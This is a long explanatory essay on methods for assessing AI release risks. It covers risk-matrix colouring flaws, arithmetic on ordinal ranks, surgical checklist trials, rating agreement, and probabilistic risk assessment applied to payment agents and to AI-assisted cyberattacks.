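A grid makes it hard to give equal risks the same colour. On a graph with severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side, all points with expected loss *n* lie on the curve likelihood = *n* / severity, which falls from left to right. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across them. If a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge passes through both cells. Points just above the curve in the green cell are then larger risks than points just below it in the red cell, which breaks weak consistency. Red and green cells can therefore never share an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours. Similarly, no cell in the left column or the bottom row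 can be red, because the curve for a small enough risk passes through all of them.

With even steps and three colours, the conditions allow only one colouring of a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix. The left column and the bottom row are green. The top right cell is red in the smaller matrix, and the top right block of four cells is red in the larger one. All other cells are yellow. Krisper notes that a five-by-five matrix has two valid colourings.

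Cox's conditions require the bottom row of the four-by-four matrix, which covers every likelihood from 0 to 25%, to be green even in the column for the worst harm. Few safety teams would like this, because a catastrophe with a one-in-five chance would be green, in the same cell as catastrophes that have almost no chance of happening. The team could add finer steps at the low end of the likelihood scale, or it could colour the cell red because it cares about catastrophes more than expected loss implies. Either choice is reasonable, but the second violates Cox's conditions. Most of the oil-industry papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined also used matrices that violated them, and some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones.

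A weaker condition is that the colour never becomes milder as either axis gets worse. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, use this rule for weather warnings and show that it is not enough. In one example, a forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and triggers no warning because each figure is below the 10% cut-off. Another forecast gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and it triggers a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke fix this by redefining the classes as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", so that the chance of worse rain counts towards the milder classes too.

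In *The risk of using risk matrices*, Thomas (2013) considers the problems impossible to fix because they come from the structure of the matrix. That is true of range compression, but the rain example shows that better definitions can remove some reversals.

### Arithmetic on ranks

Many organisations, including New Zealand's transport agency, multiply likelihood and severity ranks. The table compares two hazards, ranked on a five-step scale, under four scoring schemes. Hazard A has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and hazard B has likelihood 3 and severity 2.

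| Scoring scheme | Hazard A | Hazard B | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, multiplied | 5 | 6 | B |
| Steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, added | 6 | 5 | A |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, multiplied | 16 | 8 | A |
| Steps 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, multiplied, lowest score is worst | 5 | 12 | A |

The hazards are the same in every row, so any change in their ranking comes from the labels. On an ordinal scale, any labels that keep the steps in order describe the hazards equally well, and Krisper lists all three of these numberings. Five of the 30 oil-industry papers used the downward numbering, though it may look odd. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found that small changes to the class boundaries could change the priorities a great deal.

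The second row shows that multiplying the two ranks prioritises hazards A and B differently from adding them. This contradicts Talbot (2017), who defends matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds the ranks, and writes that multiplying them would lead to the same priorities.

Adding ranks makes sense in one situation, when every step on both axes stands for a tenfold increase. The ranks are then logarithms, and adding them is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. The blood-infection study used scales of roughly this kind. But a team that can justify tenfold steps has measured or estimated those quantities and could multiply them directly.

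AI developers use this arithmetic too. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe NVIDIA's method, which scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and the other four features each get 0.5, 1 or 2. A hazard of medium frequency (3) with the middle mark on everything else scores 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 12. A hazard of very low frequency (1) with the worst mark on everything else ranks higher, at 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. If NVIDIA had labelled the steps of those four features 1, 2 and 3 instead, the scores would be 48 and 36, and the order would flip. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score tells a team little and that relative levels are far more valuable, but relabelling the steps changes the relative levels too. Their sample entry, a disinformation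 hazard, has an initial score of 49, which no combination of these marks can produce.

NVIDIA's preliminary filter is less sensitive to how its scales are numbered. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the model's rating. Renumbering the steps in the same way on all three scales, while keeping their order, doesn't change which mark is highest. The minimum and maximum rules that Huang and colleagues proved monotonic have the same advantage. Such rules are still justified only if a 4 for autonomy is as serious as a 4 for capability, and whoever writes the scales has to defend that.

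### When no axis is likelihood

A structural heat map contains no estimate of expected loss, so its colours cannot directly contradict one. Cox's colouring theorem does not apply to a map that plots autonomy against reversibility, because its proof depends on curves along which likelihood times severity is constant, and such a map has no such curves.

This advantage is limited. A team that still reads red as "large risk" can't tell from the map whether the colours match actual losses. For example, an agent that makes irreversible payments unsupervised might cause smaller financial losses in a year than a chatbot that gives slightly wrong tax advice to millions of people.

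Arbitrary boundaries and lost detail affect structural maps just as much. In the invented map for the email-and-payments agent, an agent that can pay out up to $50,000 a day gets a 2 for scale, while agents with limits of $60,000 and $60 million both get a 3. The company could also avoid a 3 in the same way the rain forecast avoided a warning, by splitting the work between two agents that can each pay out $30,000 a day. Both would get a 2, though together they could still lose $60,000 a day.

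Colours are also a poor guide to spending, with or without a likelihood axis, because they don't show what a remedy costs or how much it would help. Talbot gives an example, though not as an objection to matrices. A leaking pipe in an office kitchen makes the floor slippery, and the risk of a minor injury rates as low. The company should still call a plumber, because the repair costs very little.

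Sums and products of structural marks are as arbitrary as those in a risk matrix. The logarithm argument does not justify them, because reversibility has no natural unit in which one step could be ten times another. The formula in *Recursive Governance* multiplies impact by autonomy, so its ranking of agents depends partly on how its designers numbered the steps.

The choice of weights can also change which risk ranks higher. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix in which each score equals 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the consequence rank. Under these weights, an "unlikely" catastrophe and an "almost certain" marginal loss both score 3.2. Equal weights put the marginal loss ahead, 3.5 to 3.0, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 put the catastrophe ahead, 3.4 to 2.9. The Army gave no reason for its weights. Wall argues that weights and colours represent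 preferences about outcomes, so they are meaningless unless they come from the decision-maker. In an AI company, that would be the executive who signs the release, not the analyst who designed the spreadsheet.

### How much can be ranked without weights

Without weights, a reviewer can say that one function is worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every feature and worse on at least one. Mathematicians call this dominance. Relabelling the marks doesn't affect dominance as long as their order stays the same, but dominance leaves many pairs of functions unranked.

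To see how many, suppose that each feature has four possible marks, all equally likely, and that the features are independent. Take two functions, X and Y. On one feature their marks are equal with probability 1/4. Otherwise each is equally likely to be the higher, so X is at least as high as Y with probability 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. With *k* features, X is at least as high on all of them with probability (5/8)^*k*, and the same goes for Y. Adding the two counts identical profiles twice, so one copy has to come off:

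share of pairs that can be ranked = 2 × (5/8)^*k* − (1/4)^*k*

For two features this is 0.781 − 0.063, or about 72%. For five it is 0.191 − 0.001, or about 19%. In these figures, identical profiles count as ranked equal.

| Features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that can be ranked | 100% | 72% | 47% | 30% | 19% | 12% |

Real features are rarely independent. If powerful agents also tend to be autonomous and hard to supervise, their risk marks rise together and a reviewer can rank more pairs. If a company puts its best safeguards on its most powerful agents, high risk marks for power come with low ones for safeguards, and the reviewer can rank fewer pairs. In either case, adding a column gives the team more to discuss, but it can make a rankable pair unrankable and never the reverse.

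The email-and-payments map has six columns and five rows, one row for each function. Dominance ranks five of the ten pairs of functions. Four are ranked because changing a supplier's bank details is at least as bad as every other function in every column, and the fifth because paying invoices is worse than paying them with confirmation. The other five pairs have no order. For example, the reviewer cannot rank paying invoices above sorting mail, because the mail function has no safeguard and the payment function has one. Payments do matter more, as almost anyone would say, but that conclusion depends on a judgement about authority and reversibility that is not in the marks.

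The US military's software table avoids this difficulty because the Department of Defense assigned an index to each of its 20 cells. Six features with four possible marks each have 4,096 combinations, too many to settle one by one. A team therefore needs rules for the combinations it cares about, such as the rule that blocks irreversible payments with too few safeguards. These rules express the judgement that weights would otherwise express, in a form that people can read and argue about.

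### Tables as aids to discussion

Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms but still recommends matrices. He argues that the group's discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and whether it is third or fourth hardly matters. The risk manager should choose the remedies, also taking into account costs and the available controls. On this view, most of the flaws appear only when someone uses a matrix alone, which Talbot says is rare.

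This defence suits structural maps well. Filling in the reversibility column may lead a team to notice that nobody has ever practised reversing a payment, even without a complete ranking. If the team means to examine every row, it doesn't matter that only a small share of pairs can be ranked.

But Talbot also says that all red risks should have high priority and that the colours divide risks into high, medium and low. That is a ranking with three levels, and a hazard put in the wrong level may never be discussed. JPT reports that most companies in the oil industry go further and treat any outcome in the red area as unacceptable, which means it has to be reduced. Wall notes that organisations also print scores inside cells of the same colour, which suggests that they find three or four levels too few. The people who fill in a table may understand that the colours are only prompts, but an executive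 who sees a single slide with two red rows and nine green ones will probably read them as a ranking. Experiments would be needed to show how strongly readers do this.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel argue that people who recommend risk matrices should have to prove that matrices improve risk decisions, and they found no published study showing this. Their evidence concerns distorted rankings and does not measure the value of discussion, so it does not settle that part of Talbot's case.

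A team can make misreading less likely by writing an action in the cell instead of a colour. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, designed its process in a similar way, to turn qualitative inputs into decisions without an unjustified switch to calculation in between. For the payment agent, the reversibility cell would read "rehearse a recall with the bank before release". Nobody can add or average such entries, and a manager who wants to skip the rehearsal has to say why.

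## Experiments with people who use checklists, risk tables and verbal ratings

Studies of people can test whether executives misread colours and whether a good discussion makes up for bad arithmetic. The strongest evidence concerns checklists, because hospitals have used one in surgery and researchers have counted the complications and deaths. Research on verbal ratings and coloured grids mostly measures how well people understand them, not whether people make better decisions with them.

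### One surgical checklist, three studies

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The original version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks that it has the right patient, that any antibiotics were given during the hour before the incision, and that the sponge count is complete. No item requires a numerical probability. For instance, if the patient is at risk of losing half a litre of blood, the team confirms that suitable drips and fluids are ready.

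Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted the checklist. The hospitals ranged from a district hospital in Tanzania with three operating rooms to Toronto General. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it, until discharge or for 30 days. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths fell from 1.5% (just under 60 patients) to 0.8% (just over 30).

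A much larger test soon followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals adopted one quickly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals to compare 109,341 procedures before adoption with 106,370 after it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

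Both studies compare one period with another, so anything else that changed in the meantime could affect the result. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, reduced this problem with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the checklist but chance decides the order. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started using it three to four weeks apart, so those already using it could be compared with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, or to 11.5% counting only procedures in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance.

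| Study | Design | Procedures or patients, before and after | Relative fall in complications | Relative fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 36% | 47% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 1% (not significant) | 8% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised order, 5 specialties in 2 hospitals | 2,212 and 3,083 | 38% | 38% (not significant) |

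The complication rates are not comparable across studies. The Norwegian researchers counted minor complications such as urinary infections, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss complications.

### Why the results differ

The Ontario study was big enough to detect a large benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is possible, but a halving of deaths like that in the eight hospitals is implausible.

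The two sides debated this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), in the medical journal *BMJ*. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the eight-hospital study, objected that the Ontario analysis came too soon after adoption and included many outpatient procedures, where deaths are rare. Neither objection is very strong. The Ontario researchers skipped the first three months of checklist use, whereas Haynes's team started collecting data in the first week. Among Ontario's inpatients, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, again a relative drop of about 8% that was not statistically significant.

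Haynes and Gawande's argument about how hospitals introduced the checklist is more convincing. In the eight-hospital study, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, information about its own weak points and a visit from the main researchers. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or other special intervention, but the province did not require team training and hospitals did not follow a standard approach. They also cite South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme with coaching and team training, but not in the others.

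David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals able to complete such a programme differ from the rest in many other ways. Across South Carolina as a whole, the programme had no measurable effect on deaths. Haynes and Gawande accepted that studies may partly be identifying hospitals that were ready to improve, but argued that motivated teams still need tools. If so, the evidence supports a programme of training and follow-up that includes a checklist, but is much weaker for a checklist alone.

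#### Ticked boxes and completed checks

Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations at first and in at least 98% later. A Danish study gives reason to doubt such figures. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The records showed 89% of checklist items completed, but the video showed 47%, with no team above 72%. The gap was widest at the pause before the incision, where the records showed 95% of items completed and the video showed 47%.

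The observers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so silent checks counted as omissions. But everyone knew about the cameras, which probably encouraged good behaviour. The study covers one operating room and cannot show what happened in Ontario, but it shows that a nurse can tick nearly every box on a screen while the team discusses about half the items.

A release review can have the same problem. A tick beside "Bank credentials expire" is weak evidence if the person who ticked it never checked. The company can attach the output of a test that tried an expired credential, which is harder to produce without doing the check.

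#### Room for improvement

A checklist can help only where people were leaving out something useful. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Better timing of antibiotics could plausibly explain much of that fall. At one hospital, the share who got antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

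At another hospital, teams carried out all six of the measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. This drop is harder to explain. Better communication or chance may have contributed, as may the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the overall result, but teams without an observer still knew about the project.

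The Norwegian data are similarly puzzling, because infections fell more than the measured changes in care seem to explain. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) examined 3,702 procedures at one of the trial hospitals. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and infections fell by about half, from 7.4% to 3.6%. Even if antibiotics at the right time prevented every infection, the drop in the unprotected share from 45.5% to 36.9% would have cut infections by only 19%. The use of warming blankets also rose, from 35.3% to 42.4%, but that increase seems too small to explain the rest.

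Another weakness of the trial is that orthopaedic operations rose from 32.7% of procedures before the checklist to 55.3% after it, although the benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for specialty and time. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also criticises the trial for excluding operations in which teams did not complete the checklist. This criticism applies to the 11.5% figure but not to the 12.4% figure, which includes those operations. Together, the two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 procedures with a partial checklist or none. That is still well below the original 19.9%, so either partial use helped or something besides the checklist was improving.

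The review also describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths and bleeding were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate was not lower. The treating teams knew which patients were in which group and could have carried habits from one to the other.

Together, these studies make it likely that a well-introduced checklist reduces complications where teams often miss useful steps. Its effect on deaths is less certain, and only ordering teams to use a checklist may achieve very little.

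### How people read words and grids

Risk matrices often label likelihood with words. David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understood such words in sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). The panel defines "unlikely" as a chance below 33% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Readers took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

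Two reviewers can therefore agree that an accident is "unlikely" while having quite different probabilities in mind. A structural heat map doesn't use words for likelihood, but people may differ just as much over what "reversible" and "autonomous" mean. Budescu's experiments did not cover such words, but it seems sensible to put the definition in the cell, such as "staff can repair it within a day", instead of in a separate guide.

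*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2022), by Holly Sutherland and colleagues, reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. A matrix did not always help people understand risks better than plain text did. Some scales rose by multiples rather than equal amounts, and people understood these better when the labels showed it. People preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, and the changes in layout did not alter this preference.

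This is useful evidence against assuming that a coloured grid is clearer than a paragraph. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel asked for proof that matrices improve decisions in organisations, and these results do not settle that question, because online participants comparing a few risks have no product deadline and no colleagues who disagree with them.

### Whether reviewers give the same rating

Inter-rater agreement matters because a rating that depends on who happens to be on duty is a poor basis for a release decision. Researchers usually correct for agreement that would arise by chance, with a statistic called kappa:

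kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing which software flaws to fix first without using probabilities. An analyst answers questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is. The answers determine how soon to repair it, from deferring the repair to making it immediately. In a small pilot, the method's designers rated nine vulnerabilities. They agreed strongly about exploitation, for which there is often public evidence, and much less about the effect on safety. Other analysts might agree less, since they didn't design the categories.

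A raw agreement rate can overstate how well assessors agree when most items get the same score, because more of their agreement could be due to chance. The two assessors in the trial by Huang, Halak and Kang agreed on 60% of controls. If each had used the four possible scores equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. If both had given 60% of the controls a score of 0 and divided the rest evenly among the other three scores, chance agreement would be about 41% and kappa only about 0.32.

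*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes to reduce such differences by replacing broad judgements with 64 observable factors. A reviewer checks whether anyone has tested a system for bias, whether the application is new, and what past incidents show, instead of estimating the chance that the system will treat people unfairly. Some of the factors, such as autonomy and the difficulty of remedying harm, would fit directly into a structural heat map.

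Breaking a vague question into parts probably helps, but assessors still have to interpret observable facts. Huang's assessors disagreed on 40% of controls even though they worked from specified files and written score definitions. Murphy and Matthews add up their factors, which brings back the problem of doing arithmetic on ranks.

### Checklists and matrices for AI developers

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. They "strongly recommended" risk matrices, which let a company compare and prioritise risks. They merely "encouraged" checklists, which they valued mainly because staff throughout a company could use them to evaluate routine decisions without sending each one to a central team.

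The evidence from experiments with people would suggest the opposite order, since checklists have at least some randomised evidence of better outcomes. But Koessler and Schuett started from an international standard and popular industry practice, then looked for methods suited to rare and extreme harms to society, rather than ranking techniques by experimental results. They also left out techniques meant to help people perform routine tasks reliably, as the surgical checklist does. Their definition of a matrix is broader than most and allows a company to cross consequences with vulnerability instead of likelihood, which produces something close to a structural heat map.

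In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 AI risk assessment frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations, and observed that it was unclear how well the frameworks assessed or reduced risk.

Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). The practitioners thought a checklist could make informal processes more regular and support employees who raise concerns, but the researchers warned that people may misuse one that does not fit their work. The study did not measure whether using a checklist made systems fairer.

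The surgical findings transfer best to release checks that resemble surgical ones, which are steps known to be useful that busy people sometimes skip, such as confirming that a payment cap works. The percentages do not transfer, because an AI team may face a harm for which nobody knows the right precaution. The findings on words and agreement apply more widely. Any team can write definitions next to its ratings and have two people rate the same system separately before they discuss it.

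None of these studies tested a structural heat map for AI against another way of reviewing the same system. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily, because they can plant faults instead of waiting for rare accidents. They could give every reviewer the same file on a payment agent, with one serious fault hidden in it, and give half the reviewers a heat map to fill in. If 50% of reviewers found the fault without the map and 70% found it with the map, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Other files should contain no serious fault, so that researchers can check whether the map also makes reviewers block agents that are safe to release.

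## Probabilistic risk assessment and expert estimates applied to AI

A heat map can show that an agent's payments are irreversible and poorly guarded, but a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards also wants to know how often payments will go wrong. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates this by splitting an accident into steps and assigning each a probability. If accidents are common enough, people can later compare the estimate with the actual accident rate.

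### From a forged invoice to a number

A PRA begins with an initiating event, which could lead to an accident. For the agent that pays suppliers, this could be the arrival of a forged invoice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company expects 200 forgeries a year and has three safeguards that each miss 10% of forgeries. The agent looks for signs of forgery, a program matches the invoice to a purchase order, and a person confirms the payment.

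An event tree follows the invoice forward in time and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails.

| What happens to the forged invoice | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects it | 200 × 0.9 | 180 |
| The agent misses it, the program stops it | 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 18 |
| Both miss it, the person stops it | 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| All three miss it and the company pays | 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |

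The company would pay a forged invoice about once every five years. If each one costs $50,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The analyst joins causes with AND if the failure needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. For example, the approver might click "yes" without reading 4% of the time, and 6.25% of forgeries might fool even a careful reader. Either is enough for a miss, so the chance of a miss is 0.04 + 0.0625 − (0.04 × 0.0625) = 0.10. The subtraction avoids double-counting forgeries that would have succeeded both ways. The 10% for the approver in the event tree could come from this calculation.

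Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so analysts give each one a range. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the company is 90% sure that each miss rate is between 5% and 20%, and that the number of forgeries is between 50 and 800. If the uncertainty in each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result runs from about 0.03 forged payments a year, or one in 30 years, to about 1.25 a year.

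### Three safeguards with one weakness

Multiplying 10% by itself three times is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Now suppose that one forgery in 100 comes from a criminal who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox. The invoice has a genuine purchase order number and a familiar sender, and all three safeguards miss it. They miss the other forgeries independently, 9.1% of the time, so each safeguard still misses 10% overall:

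0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.10

The chance that all three miss a forgery is now

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ = 0.0107

This is almost eleven times the earlier figure.

| Forgeries that defeat all three safeguards through the shared weakness | Chance that all three miss | Forged payments a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.2 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 1.07% | 2.1 | $107,000 |
| 5% | 5.01% | 10.0 | $501,000 |

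A team that tested each safeguard separately would measure a 10% miss rate in every row, so it could not tell which row described its system. To find out, it would have to send the same forgeries, including some from a hacked mailbox, through all three safeguards.

Multiplication still works if the analyst uses conditional probabilities, the chance that each step fails given that the earlier ones failed. In the second row, the agent misses 10% of forgeries. The program misses 18% of those that got past the agent, and the person misses 59% of those that got past both. Forgeries that reach the person are much harder to spot than average because the earlier checks caught the easy ones.

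The result of 2.1 payments a year is also above the simulation's range of 0.03 to 1.25. The simulation varied the inputs but always assumed independence, so its range left out the most important uncertainty.

The 1% weakness also changes which remedy is best. Halving the approver's miss rate would halve the loss if the safeguards were independent, but with the weakness, halving the miss rate for ordinary forgeries would reduce the loss by only about 3%. Phoning suppliers on a number already on file would reduce it much more.

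### The record in nuclear power and spaceflight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees but concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979.

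Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The team's ranking of causes was therefore useful, even though reviewers distrusted the total risk estimate.

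It is still hard to judge the accuracy of the study's total estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the estimated rate, the expected number is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so the record is compatible with the estimate. Worldwide, five power reactors have had major core melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, when the same rate would predict one. But the study examined two American plants, not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, and three of the five melts shared one very large-scale cause, the tsunami at Fukushima.

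NASA had less faith in such calculations. Early in the Apollo programme, an analysis gave a discouragingly low chance of success, and the agency largely turned away from the method until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and management the lowest. Feynman pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

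NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, a precise figure that they had no model of failures to justify. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million. An AI developer asked for a probability could also give a precise number without a model to justify it.

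*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilistic risk assessment with deterministic rules, which must hold however unlikely the accident seems. A payment cap enforced in software is one such rule, and the company would keep it even if its PRA gave a low expected loss.

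### A workbook for general-purpose AI

Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of an accident by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves. A neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system may fail in a way that nobody included in the fault tree. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt the method to these conditions with a spreadsheet workbook.

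Assessors go through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to a harm. The scenarios include harms the system could cause by doing something dangerous well, such as finding a way into a power grid, or by doing a useful job badly. Assessors can also look for pairs of features that are more dangerous together than apart.

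Assessors then give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. Most likelihood levels cover a tenfold range. The top level runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. For a misuse scenario, assessors can multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card lists the highest level in each group.

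Assessors use their judgement to set the numbers, supported by whatever evidence they have. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor can use this rate as partial evidence for one step in a misuse scenario, after considering how closely the test resembles real use.

Wide probability bands avoid false precision in a single estimate, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the estimates together. If three steps each have a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the probability of the whole scenario is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, a range that spans three likelihood levels. The final table is also a risk matrix, so it reduces a detailed causal analysis to an ordinal score.

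When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team records the highest well-justified estimate. This protects against complacency, but adding assessors can raise the score even if the system has not changed. Report cards from companies with teams of different sizes may therefore not be directly comparable.

Specialists from established risk fields reviewed the method and particularly liked the step-by-step scenarios and the record of assumptions. Nobody has compared its estimates with outcomes. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook, it was an alpha version in initial user testing. They acknowledge that estimates for rare or unprecedented events are difficult to validate and may not be perfectly reproducible. A thorough assessment can also take too much time and expertise for an urgent release decision.

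### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further and estimate losses in dollars. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. The researchers estimate everything once for attackers without AI and again for attackers with AI of a given ability, and call the difference uplift.

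There is little direct evidence of how much AI helps with each step, so scores on hacking tests serve as a substitute. An expert might be told the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, and then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI is to develop a particular piece of malware. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

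Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the figures for attackers without AI from threat reports and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each risk model. For attackers with AI, the team approached 43 experts, nine of whom supplied estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

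For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the output for implausible values.

With the AI available in autumn 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. One reason given in the language model's explanations was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the decrease may come from how the model's estimates represented uncertainty. The original estimates had long upper tails, meaning a small chance of very large values. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

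Ransomware was the only scenario that both human experts and the language model estimated. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together sometimes produced an increase in total risk more than ten times as large with the experts' figures as with the language model's. This is another reason for caution about the other eight risk models, which depend on the language model's estimates.

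The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability.

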